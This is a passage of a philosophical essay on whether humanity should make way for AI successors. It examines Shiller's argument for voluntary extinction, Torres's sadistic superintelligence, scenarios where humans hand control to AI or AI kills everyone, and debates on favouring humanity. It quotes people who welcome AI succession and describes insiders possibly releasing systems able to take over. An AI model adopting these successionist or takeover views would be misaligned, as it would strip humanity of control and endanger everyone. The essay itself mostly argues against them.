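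A digital mind could also run faster. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think that a digital mind with human abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than we do. It might then live through thousands of years of experience in a single year. Running twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware, at least at first, so speed doesn't much reduce the computing needed for each year of experience. But it lets one mind benefit from far more resources than a human could use. These benefits go to a mind that already exists, so they count even on person-affecting views that give no weight to creating happy people.

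In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen doubts that how long an experience feels matters in itself. If he is right, a mind that runs a thousand times faster than ours might gain no more from an hour of pleasure than we do. This doubt has less force for goods other than pleasure, since a mind that wrote a thousand good novels in a year would have written them however long the year felt.

Designers might also give digital minds more pleasure. Evolution shaped human feelings to help our ancestors reproduce, and it gave us boredom and satiety, which soon dull our enjoyments. It may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, and no single meal can improve them as much. Designers free of these pressures could build minds whose pleasures were as intense as our worst agonies. Shulman and Bostrom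 call this possibility more speculative than the others.

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, designers could create it even more easily by building minds that want very little. A mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist. Hardly anyone would think that humanity had a reason to make room for a trillion such minds. That seems to be a problem for this theory of welfare but not for every argument about super-beneficiaries, because designers could instead build minds that want love or knowledge and easily find them.

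*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. Copying produces a crowd whose members need not benefit more than a human does, while speed and intense pleasure could produce an individual who benefits far more. People who refuse to add up different people's claims can dismiss the crowd but not the individual. The size of the crowd is also uncertain, because an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or the same person running twice.

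Experts seem to find the crowd more likely, at least in the short run. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 people who worked on digital minds, AI, forecasting, philosophy and related subjects. The median respondent thought it 90 per cent likely that computers could in principle have experiences, and 50 per cent likely that someone would create such a system by 2050. If the first one arrived by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within another five years. But most doubted that minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much to the total within ten years. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously, so the probabilities may be too high.

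The same respondents disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives. Some expected designers to aim for well-being, and others expected neglect and suffering during training. If the pessimists are right, a larger population of digital minds would be a reason not to create them.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that naively respecting those interests could be a disaster for humanity. They don't conclude that humans should disappear.

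### Shiller's argument

Shiller does argue that we should make way. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the faults that afflict humans, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy. Artificial creatures could therefore live much better than we do.
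3. Land, energy, raw materials and effort are limited, and they would do more good if we spent them on artificial lives than on human ones.
4. If we can make life much better for future generations without giving up much ourselves, we ought to do it, even if different individuals will then exist.
5. Having artificial successors instead of human descendants would be such an improvement.
6. So, once we can create such successors, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

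Shiller assumes the first two steps and admits that he can't properly defend machine consciousness in a paper on ethics. The second step is more doubtful than he suggests, because companies build AI systems to do work, and a system can do good work without having a good life. But his conclusion applies only once we can make successors whose lives are significantly better than ours, so if the first digital minds had bad lives, that would delay when it applies without refuting it.

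Step 4 is the Future Beneficence Principle. Shiller defends it by starting from a principle that is harder to reject, that we should not benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. Almost everyone accepts this about climate change, even though our emissions also affect who will be born. Someone might accept this principle but reject the Future Beneficence Principle because they think harming people is worse than failing to help them. Shiller replies that this distinction makes little sense when our actions affect who will exist. Our emissions can affect the distant future only by bringing about a worse-off population instead of a better-off one. If doing that is wrong, he argues, we should equally prefer the better-off population when we can bring it about by making an effort.

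He adds that almost every policy with large effects on the distant future does both good and harm. If only the harms counted, we would have to reject policies that made the future much better overall.

This is a good defence, and it makes the argument harder to reject than one that relies on 10¹⁶ extra lives. Even Frick accepts that, if we are going to create someone, we have a reason to create whoever would live better. Shiller can say that the next generation will exist anyway and we are only choosing what it will be like. He compares this to Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, according to which parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller thinks it is irrelevant that some of these children would be AIs.

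But choosing between two embryos ends only the chance of one particular child. Step 5 assumes that replacing human descendants with artificial ones is similar, and that better lives could make up for anything important that disappears with humanity. People who think humanity is valuable for its own sake will reject that assumption, though they may accept everything in step 4.

### What Shiller does not ask for

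Shiller's conclusion is less drastic than it sounds. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that humanity could end through "generational replacement" or by petering out, with each generation much smaller than the last. If every couple had one child, for example, the population would halve each generation. Starting from eight billion people, with thirty years to a generation, it would take about a thousand years to reach the last person.

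He also leaves open whether we would do wrong by refusing. He says he is "neither affirming nor denying" an obligation, and that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and conclude that giving way would be supererogatory, meaning that morality recommends it but doesn't demand it.

Even the recommendation holds only if living people lose comparatively little. Humanity in Shiller's argument is therefore more like Singer's man at the pond, who gives up little compared with what the child gains, than like the technician. If Scheffler is right that people would lose much of what they value by knowing they were among the last, step 4 applies only if having artificial successors would prevent most of that loss.

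### Imperfection, enhancement and diversity

The first objection Shiller considers is that human faults make our lives deeper. An achievement may be worth more if we could have failed, and a life without obstacles might be happy but empty. Shiller grants this, but he thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had given us just the right amount of misery. Nobody teaches children to be bad with money so that they will value financial security more when they get it. And if some faults do improve a life, we can build them into our successors, who could be mortal or unlucky in love. He seems right about this, because a limit that designers chose would be as real an obstacle to them as our own limits are to us.

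The second objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies and minds that were not designed for easy repair. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point, adding that a sufficiently radical change might destroy the identity of the person it was meant to help. Shiller's stronger reply is that even perfected humans would need food and space, while artificial creatures might need much less of both.

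That reply assumes that improved humans would still have bodies. If people could move their minds onto computers and survive, they might need as few resources as any AI, and nobody would have to be replaced. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, says that many people in Silicon Valley want this for themselves. They expect a digital species to supplant ours, but they want its members to be transformed humans. It is hard to say whether they would survive the transfer. If the computer contained only a copy of someone, she would die when she gave up her body.

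The third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from each other far more than humans do, and that a smaller human presence would leave more room for nature. He also thinks it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off than others just to make the world more varied. Finally, he says we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities.

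The last reply is a large concession, because humanity would then survive. If every couple had one child, the population would fall to about eight million after ten generations, a thousandth of what it is today. Ending humanity at that point would free almost no more resources for anyone else. So even if all of Shiller's other steps are sound, scarcity is a much better reason for having fewer humans than for having none. How humans and AI systems should divide the world's resources is a separate question.

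### Torres and the sadistic superintelligence

Torres (2014), in *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right*, starts from two more extreme premises. The first is the utilitarian view that the right action is the one that maximises the happiness of sentient life on Earth. The second is that one superintelligent AI could be happier than all humans combined, much as one human might be happier than all the world's ants. Torres first concludes that we may have a duty to create such an AI, because not creating it would deprive the universe of its happiness.

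Torres then imagines that the AI is a sadist that enjoys torturing and killing people. Unplugging it would save humanity but destroy more happiness than it saved. These premises imply that we should let the AI torture and kill us. Torres also imagines a second AI that bears us no ill will but loves making paperclips and could use the atoms in our bodies. It would also be permitted to destroy us if it gained more happiness than we lost. Torres compares this to building a house, which people do without asking the worms and squirrels on the plot.

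A utilitarian would look for a third option. Suppose that the sadist's happiness is worth ten billion human lives and that it would lose a tenth of this happiness if we merely stopped it from hurting anyone. Stopping it would then save eight billion lives at a loss equivalent to one billion, so utilitarians should stop it. But if its happiness were worth a trillion human lives, even a 1 per cent loss would be equivalent to ten billion. Utilitarians would then have to let it carry on, unless someone could redesign the AI to enjoy something harmless just as much.

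The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Doubting that such an AI will ever exist isn't enough, because a moral theory should give acceptable answers about cases that could happen, and this one seems possible. We can be much more confident that a torturer's enjoyment, however great, doesn't oblige anyone to submit to him than that only total happiness matters. The AI case is therefore better evidence against the utilitarian premise than for the conclusion.

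The comparison with squirrels doesn't support that premise. Most people accept building a house where squirrels live, but they would condemn a builder who tortured the squirrels for fun, however much he enjoyed it.

The sadistic superintelligence is a strong objection to utilitarianism but hardly an objection to Shiller's argument, which doesn't assume that we must always maximise happiness. Someone who gives up the utilitarian premise could, for example, ignore pleasure taken in cruelty, which deals with the sadist but not the AI that makes paperclips. A constraint against killing deals with both. Neither change affects Shiller's argument, because nobody in his proposal enjoys cruelty or kills anyone.

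Shiller says that sceptics may read his argument as a reductio, treating its conclusion as proof that a premise is false. He names three premises they might reject. They could deny that we can build conscious machines or know that we have done so, which he finds very reasonable, though it leaves the moral question open. They could say that humanity has a value nothing else could replace. Or they could say that we owe little to future generations, which he calls an extreme view.

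Shiller's conclusion is weaker evidence against his premises than Torres's conclusion is against Torres's, because people are much more certain that they need not submit to torture than that it would be wrong for humanity to dwindle peacefully. Shiller also suspects that people resist his conclusion out of bias towards their own species. Swapping the roles is one way to test for this bias. If a human sadist wanted to torture a population of gentle AI systems, most people would still say that his pleasure could not justify it, so their judgment about Torres's case isn't just loyalty to humans. But suppose that a contented AI civilisation had to dwindle to make way for a species of much happier humans. Some people would see nothing wrong with that and still object to Shiller's proposal, and they would need to explain why the two cases differ.

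### Dwindling, losing control and dying

People who talk about AI replacing humanity may mean any of three outcomes, which differ greatly for people now alive. Humans could dwindle by choice, as Shiller proposes. They could lose control of their future but go on living. Or AI systems could kill them. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us, but Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to humans.

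| Outcome | What living people would lose |
|---|---|
| Humanity dwindles by choice | Children they might otherwise have had, and the expectation that humanity will go on |
| Humans lose control | Their say over what happens to them and their children, though perhaps not comfort or wealth |
| AI kills everyone | The rest of their lives, and everything in the other two rows |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose only some of their control, and no AI has to gain what they lose. If automated trading disrupted the food supply, for example, people would have less control over whether they ate, even if no machine governed them. The paper also describes Bales's distinction between three ways AI could disempower people. It could dominate them, leave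 them unable to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in determining their future. People could be disenfranchised in this way even if they were richer than anyone is now.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, described how humanity might give way to AI in a Harvard lecture, which he adapted as OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*. The views are his own, not OpenAI's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than any human could. Its managers only slow it down, so they have a strong incentive to hand over control, and competition pushes every other company to do the same. Humans might then live well on the wealth the machines generate, or they might gradually cease to matter. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball thinks we should find the loss of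 human primacy outrageous.

Others are resigned to handing control to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone who builds AI at a large company and expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He would prefer a different outcome, but calls this one "still much better than what I actually fear most", which is that everyone might die. He is surely right, but that is no reason to hand over control if humans could keep it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that humans could keep control once superintelligent AI exists. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build it. The AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak both reject a handover, and Barak hopes that AI systems under human control can help keep other systems in check.

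Arguments for one outcome don't carry over to the others. Shiller's argument depends on there being little harm to living people, so it can't support killing them. It doesn't support an early handover of control either. A voluntary decline could last for centuries, and it would stay voluntary only if each generation could change its mind and have more children. People who had lost control might not be able to do that. They also might not be able to stop an AI from killing them, so losing control is dangerous even if the systems that take over treat people well at first.

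### Welfare, intelligence and evolution

Shiller argues that humanity should give way because our successors would have better lives. Many people who publicly welcome AI succession have other reasons. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) distinguishes utilitarians, who want to maximize well-being, from accelerationists, who want to maximize intelligence, complexity and energy use. The commentary is hostile to both groups.

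Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, belongs mainly to the second of AI Frontiers' groups. He has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist succession". Asked about AI causing human extinction, he said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK." In an interview for a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AI systems to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, he began, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

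Someone can agree about DNA without accepting eight billion deaths, because people would lose their lives. The comparison with children doesn't support the argument much either. Parents hope that their children will outlive and perhaps surpass them, but nobody thinks that a gifted child has the right to kill his parents. And even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good, just as the certainty of death doesn't make it good to die young.

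Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded effective accelerationism, thinks that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". His premise is about intelligence, regardless of whether the new minds would feel anything. By his standard, a galaxy full of brilliant machines with no experiences would be a triumph, whereas by Shiller's it would be worthless and a galaxy full of happy but simple minds would be far better. The two kinds of argument can therefore justify different successors, and they support each other only if the most intelligent minds also turn out to have the best lives.

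Intelligence is also a much weaker reason for a sacrifice. A stranger in the corridor can tell the technician what he will lose if she leaves, but she could refuse to make the universe more intelligent without anyone losing anything. Intelligence may be valuable partly because of what it does for beings who can enjoy their lives, but then the argument is about welfare.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, appeals to both. In September 2025 he organised a symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Sigal Samuel, who attended, describes the event in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). Faggella told the audience that we could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". By Samuel's account, he described consciousness as a flame and humanity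 as the torch now carrying it, and wondered whether AI could carry it further and create kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine.

If the flame is consciousness, Faggella's argument is closer to Shiller's than to Verdon's and depends as much as Shiller's does on whether AI systems would be conscious. According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Faggella thinks we have a duty to produce a superior species and then step aside. The torch image supports creating conscious AI, but one torch can light another without going out, so the image gives no reason for humans to disappear unless they can't coexist with the AI. Stepping aside needs a separate argument, such as Shiller's claim about scarce resources.

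Over drinks after the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." A novelist may be glad that people will read her books after she dies, but few novelists would think this made it all right to murder them.

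Some effective altruists have a more careful argument from welfare. They say that an AI that took over might continue civilisation, so someone who cares impartially about the far future can't assume that a takeover would be as bad as an asteroid strike. How bad it would be depends on how well the AI systems lived and what they valued, and we know little about either. They compare humanity's replacement to one human generation giving way to the next. The argument is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to delay AI only to maximise future welfare. But generations give way because their members grow old and die, so the comparison suits a peaceful decline and not a violent takeover. People who make this argument can accept that, and may still think that killing everyone alive would be a moral disaster, however well the AI systems lived afterwards.

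Another argument depends on AI systems being wiser than we are. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein, quoted in AI Frontiers, favours handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. This argument supports giving up control but not extinction. If the AI systems were wiser, they would presumably see what was wrong with killing people. Even the case for giving up control is incomplete, because we could ask the systems for advice without letting them decide. We would also find it hard to tell a wise system from a merely persuasive one.

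Critics of succession sometimes explain why people believe in it instead of answering the arguments for it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who build dangerous technology need a story in which they are heroes and the future is good, and that the idea of a worthy successor gives them one. That may well explain why the idea is popular among them, but people can have self-serving reasons for believing something true. Similarly, Shiller's suspicion that people resist replacement because they are attached to their own species doesn't settle whether they should resist, since the attachment may be a bias or a good reason to refuse.

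## Whether humans may favour humanity

Most people think it is fine to favour one's family but wrong to favour one's race. Both are forms of partiality, which means giving extra moral weight to those one is related to. Anyone who refuses to make way for AI out of loyalty to humanity therefore has to explain why this loyalty is more like favouring one's family than favouring one's race.

### Williams and the benevolent aliens

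Bernard Williams defended that loyalty in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He agrees with his critics that human beings have no special importance to the universe, but he argues that nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view. Human beings matter to us, and he thinks that is enough to justify the loyalty. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

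Critics want a deeper reason for favouring humanity, such as our intelligence or culture. Williams asks why these should count for more than the astonishing variety of insects. We could answer that we value them, but we value human beings too. Answering that intelligence and culture are simply better assumes again that some things are important to the universe.

Williams then imagines aliens who are kinder and more reasonable than we are and have long experience of running peaceful societies. They offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist, perhaps under the banner "Defend humanity". He compares the resisters to Basques defending their culture. In ordinary life we seldom have to put loyalty to our species into words, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to loyalty to its own.

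Finally, Williams supposes that the aliens find our prejudices incurable and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. People who think morality should be free of any special attachment to humans might have to agree. If they were reluctant, he doesn't see how they could be sure their reluctance wasn't just another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

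But one answer doesn't depend on taking sides. Anyone with a life to lose would have the same permission to save themselves as the technician, and the same right not to be killed for others' benefit. If humans planned to remove a peaceful alien species to improve the galaxy, the aliens could appeal to the same principles. Someone with no special loyalty to humans can therefore resist removal, and she can check that she isn't just being selfish by asking whether she would let the aliens resist too. Williams's challenge is much harder for utilitarians, who accept such principles only as useful rules.

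The bioethicist Julian Savulescu gave the weaker answer that self-interest could make it rational to resist even if morality required us to give in. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, objects that this doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether resistance could be *morally* justified. Grau is right about self-interest, but his objection doesn't apply to a personal permission, which is part of morality.

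The permission and the right protect people from being killed. If the aliens only asked us to stop having children, we would be free to refuse, but we would still have to decide whether we should. Loyalty to humanity matters more in this case, because it could be a reason to keep humanity going even if the aliens would make better use of the planet.

Williams also attacks the impartial observer, whom utilitarians often imagine taking on everyone's suffering equally. He thinks that doing this even for a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it would annihilate the planet. Peter Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take on everyone's happiness too. Grau answers that no sane person could bear so much agony, whatever pleasures came with it. Grau may be right about what people can bear, but a judge doesn't have to feel each victim's pain to see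 that a thousand injuries are worse than one.

### Whether it is like racism

Speciesism is giving human interests more weight than the equal interests of other beings. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer says that this bias parallels racism and sexism in important respects. His answer to Williams's question, which Grau quotes, is "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find no alternative to removing us, but says that if one did, we should reject the instinct to side with our own species. Savulescu adds that being human is only a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom, which has no more moral significance than race.

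Williams had anticipated the comparison with racism and pointed out two differences. One is that racists usually defended themselves with false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas people who favour humans don't seem to need any further claim. Savulescu objects that this difference is accidental, since racists could have stopped giving reasons. Grau replies that Williams was only describing how the two attitudes actually work. But then the difference doesn't help much, because a prejudice isn't any better when people hold it without giving reasons. Williams accepted that the difference didn't prove the human prejudice was innocent.

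The second and more important difference is that people of other races can speak for themselves and animals can't. A white man who thinks the only question about race is how "we" should treat "them" is therefore already prejudiced, whereas Williams thinks this is the only question there could be about animals. But he says that anyone who took this attitude to his aliens would have "seriously underestimated the problem". The same would be true of AI systems that had interests of their own and could argue for them, so this difference can't justify favouring humans over such systems.

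Kagan, who argued that no one has justified the permission to do less than the best, also criticised Singer, in a paper called "What's Wrong with Speciesism?" Singer's case against speciesism relies on the principle that like interests deserve equal consideration. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, sets out Kagan's objection as a dilemma about the word "like":

- If it means that the interests matter equally to the beings who have them, the principle seems false. Two prisoners may suffer equally, but if one is innocent and the other is being justly punished, many people think the innocent one's pain matters more.
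- If it means that the interests are alike in every morally relevant way, the principle is hard to deny, but it doesn't say whether species is morally relevant. Singer would have to assume that it isn't, which is what he set out to prove.

Singer chose the first meaning and replied that punishment can be justified by the crimes it deters. Jaquet finds this unpersuasive because it explains why we should punish guilty people but not why their suffering should matter less. He adds that nearly everyone thinks parents should put their own child's interests ahead of a stranger's equal interests, which is another apparent exception to the principle.

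Kagan's objection seems sound, but it shows only that one argument against speciesism fails, not that species matters. Kagan also doubts that most people are speciesists. He points out that nobody thinks Superman matters less than we do because he belongs to another species. Kagan thinks people give extra weight to *persons*, meaning rational and self-conscious beings, and to those who could have been persons. On that view, an AI system that was a person would count as much as a human, so the view gives us no reason to favour ourselves over it.

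Jaquet thinks speciesism is wrong for the simpler reason that it discriminates by species, which is a merely biological property like skin colour. This is a good argument against preferring carbon to silicon, but it doesn't rule out favouring those we share a past with, because a shared past isn't merely biological.

In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu offer a defence of this kind, although Savulescu had been one of Williams's main critics. They change the burning building case so that a rescuer can save only one of two beings. If the choice is between a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent alien who is a person, they think she must save the alien. If the human is also a person, they find it plausible that she may choose the human. They suggest her reason would be that she shares, only with other humans, the long history in which our species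 developed the capacities that make us persons.

The difficulty is that members of a race can also share a history. Pugh and colleagues agree that a rescuer can't justify saving one person instead of two on the grounds that the one shares her race. They think partiality is reasonable only when the relationship behind it is valuable in itself, and they admit that partiality for humanity may be a bias like racism.

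To test this, suppose that humans and aliens had worked together and brought up their children side by side for three hundred years. A rescuer who passed over an alien to save a human stranger would then look much like a racist. If choosing the human seems acceptable in the original case, that may be because the alien has only just arrived. By the same reasoning, any permission to favour humans over AI persons would weaken as those persons became part of ordinary life.

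The charge of racism is therefore serious when people favour humans in sharing out rescue, legal protection or resources, but much weaker when people refuse to be removed. Racists have driven out or killed whole peoples on the grounds that others would make better use of the land. The victims didn't need to show that they were superior, or even that they were entitled to favour their own group, to object.

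### Replacing one's family

In *Why I Am Not a Successionist* (2025), the AI researcher Nina Panickssery compares humanity to a family. She concedes that a definition of moral value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to AI replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind. She would not want her relatives killed or sterilised to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she thinks that people who welcome AI succession ignore this kind of preference.

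Panickssery says the preference is hardwired by biology. A commenter replied that he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed him and worked hard to suppress it. This is a fair objection to the biological explanation, because we evolved bad impulses as well as good ones. But the comparison with favouring one's own child doesn't depend on biology. A man who adopts a daughter would refuse to exchange her for a happier child, and few people would think he needs to overcome this.

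The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a more general account of such refusals. According to Pugh and colleagues, he thought we have reason to keep a valuable thing that exists even if we could replace it with something more valuable. They give the example of demolishing the Great Pyramid to build a finer one on the same spot. People may also cherish something because of what it has been to them, such as an old dining table where a family has had its best conversations. Cohen thought we have both kinds of reason to preserve human beings, who are valuable in their own way and "are us".

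Both accounts are persuasive about things and people that already exist. The family comparison is much less persuasive against Shiller's proposal that humanity should dwindle voluntarily, since nobody would kill or sterilise anyone. A closer comparison is a couple who adopt instead of having a biological child. They aren't disloyal to their family, although their biological line may end with them. Anyone who objects to a whole species doing the same has to think that humanity itself is worth keeping, as Cohen and Frick do.

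### Permission or duty

Loyalty to one's family can be a duty. If a father could save either his daughter or two strangers, many people would think it wrong of him to save the strangers. Williams's question suggests that loyalty to humanity can also be a duty, and that a human who sides with the aliens is a kind of traitor.

But the father would be giving up his daughter's life, and she can expect him to protect her. If he gave up his own life for the two strangers, people would admire him. Partiality towards humanity should allow for the same difference. Someone who decides to have no children, hoping to leave more room for AI, gives up something of her own and betrays nobody. If an engineer released a dangerous system because he thought its descendants would be happier than ours, he would be giving up other people's lives, including those of children who were relying on adults to protect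 them. So partiality permits people to refuse such sacrifices, and it can require them not to sacrifice others, but it doesn't require anyone to want humanity to last.

A permission to favour humanity may also help the official who has to decide for everyone. A personal permission let her give extra weight only to her own life, which made almost no difference against 10¹⁶ successors. This one would let her give extra weight to all eight billion human lives. If each human may count for a thousand AI systems with equally good lives, she may refuse to sacrifice humanity for up to eight trillion of them.

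To refuse 10¹⁶ AI systems, she would have to count each human as equal to 1.25 million of them. If the same weight applied to aliens, a rescuer could save one human and let a million benevolent aliens die. Hardly anyone who thinks a rescuer may choose one human over *one* alien would go that far. Pugh and colleagues think our reasons to favour humanity are very weak and apply only after we have met our stricter duties to other persons. McMahan, whom they cite, doubts that species membership matters at all, but says that even if it did, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans. Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh his reasons for keeping what exists, though he thought we should still lament what we lost.

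Many parents would let any number of strangers die to save their child, so some partiality may have no limit. But few people feel as strongly about the human species as they do about their children. Parents could oppose a plan to kill everyone out of loyalty to their children, which is much stronger than loyalty to the species, because the plan would kill their children too. That objection wouldn't apply to a peaceful decline over centuries.

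Partiality therefore seems to raise the threshold at which sacrifice is required without removing it. But humans need to appeal to partiality only if they can owe sacrifices to successors who don't yet exist. If they can't, they may refuse to make way without favouring their own species. Partiality matters more once there are AI persons who would suffer or die unless humans gave something up.

### Eigenism

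The September 2026 AI Frontiers commentary that criticises both kinds of successionist also recommends an alternative called Eigenism. On this theory, each individual should care about others' welfare in proportion to how closely connected they are. A mother should care most about her child and less about a stranger, but still have compassion for the stranger. The commentary presents Eigenism as a balance between utilitarianism and egoism, and says Eigenists could give AI systems moral consideration without letting them replace humans.

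Whether Eigenism favours humanity depends on the weights. Suppose that a woman gives her daughter's welfare full weight, a human stranger's a hundredth and an AI system's a ten-thousandth. Each stranger then counts as much as a hundred AI systems, and eight billion people count as much as 800 billion. If more than 800 billion AI systems would benefit, and possible ones count, she should favour them under Eigenism. So Eigenism is another way of raising the threshold at which humanity should give way to AI. Eigenists could avoid having a threshold by giving AI systems no weight, but then it wouldn't matter if people tortured conscious machines for fun.

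Eigenism also has the defect Kagan found in Scheffler's multiplier. If only the weighted total matters, the woman may kill 99 strangers to save her daughter. Eigenism therefore needs a constraint against killing too, which would protect humanity from violent replacement whatever the weights.

Another problem is that connections can favour AI. A comment on *Alignment and Succession* describes hypothetical future people who support succession because they find their own AI system compassionate, intelligent and poetic. Someone who talked to such a system every day might be more closely connected to it than to a villager on another continent. AI Frontiers also calls for AI systems themselves to follow a morality like Eigenism. An Eigenist AI might be most closely connected to copies of itself, and would then put them first. Designers could tell it to use its users' connections instead of its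 own, but then it would be serving their partiality and wouldn't be an Eigenist itself.

Eigenism describes something true about how people care for each other, but it is better as an account of what individuals may do with their own time and money than as a rule for AI systems or for deciding humanity's future.

### The charge against utilitarians in AI companies

AI Frontiers argues that utilitarians at AI companies are an "insider threat" to humanity, because their theory could recommend replacing us with happier AI systems. The commentary says that people with roots in effective altruism, which it calls utilitarian-aligned, are most concentrated at Anthropic and have also led alignment work at OpenAI and DeepMind. It says that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction, but that they might accept a risk of it. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control, some utilitarians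 might release AI systems able to take over, because they thought that following the vote would sacrifice too much future happiness.

The claim about the theory is right, but the evidence about people is much weaker. Much of it consists of marriages, a shared house and past ties to effective altruism, which don't show what anyone would do with a dangerous AI system. AI Frontiers also cites the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior to us. That is alarming if he is right, but it is one researcher's estimate, and someone could expect AI to be morally superior without being a utilitarian.

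Utilitarians' best answer is that their own theory supports caution. Nobody knows whether AI systems would have good lives, or any experiences at all, and extinction can't be reversed. If the future could last a billion years, waiting a century to find out would use up one ten-millionth of it, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of an empty or miserable future by more than one in ten million. Utilitarians also have reason to distrust anyone, including themselves, who would risk eight billion lives on the basis of a private calculation. Leaving humans a small share of the universe's resources would take very little from their successors. According to AI Frontiers, Bostrom's paper considers a compromise in which humans keep 0.01 per cent.

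This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians should want to rush, but it doesn't fully answer the example of the vote. If the public decided to keep humans in control *forever*, waiting would gain nothing, and a utilitarian who was confident that the AI systems would flourish would have to see the decision as an immense loss. She could still obey it because she thought overriding votes usually does harm. AI Frontiers can fairly reply that humanity's survival would then depend on her judgment about what usually does harm.

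It proposes that the US government block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies once AI systems can do more of the research. That would mean investigating employees' philosophical beliefs, which they could easily hide. A better remedy would be to make sure no small group can release such a system on its own, whatever its members believe. This would also stop people who want to maximise intelligence and people who just want to beat a competitor.

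### Whether AI could be one of us

Partiality towards "our own kind" favours humans over AI only if AI systems aren't our kind. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the human population has always been made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we wouldn't be very bothered, and concludes that species can't matter to us. Grau replies that we would still regard the silicon half as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics and doesn't depend on it. If Grau is right, being made of silicon wouldn't by itself exclude an AI system from humanity.

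But the silicon people in this example have always lived among us as neighbours, friends and relatives. Today's AI systems have a much weaker connection to us, because they have learned from a great deal of human writing but haven't lived through our history. If partiality depends on shared history, as Pugh and colleagues argue, it would extend to AI systems only slowly, if at all.

Panickssery accepts successors who arise gradually, as we did from apes, if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. By this standard, AI systems built in a laboratory are more like the llamas. People who had moved their minds onto computers might be more like descendants, and she thinks she might accept that if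 the copies were the same people living equally real lives.

Coming from human culture isn't enough to make an AI our descendant in any sense that matters. *Should The Future Be Human?* describes a paperclip-making AI that isn't conscious, makes no art and erases all records of human history. That AI could have learned from every book we ever wrote. An AI that loved some of those books, wrote its own and cared what became of us would have a far better claim to be one of us, just as an adopted child belongs to a family without sharing its genes.

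If some AI systems did become our kind in this way, partiality would give us no reason to put humans ahead of them. That would strengthen their claim to a share of what we have, but not the case for replacing us. A couple who adopt a second child might come to love her as much as the first, but it would still be wrong for them to get rid of the first because the second is happier.

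## Replies that give AI welfare equal weight

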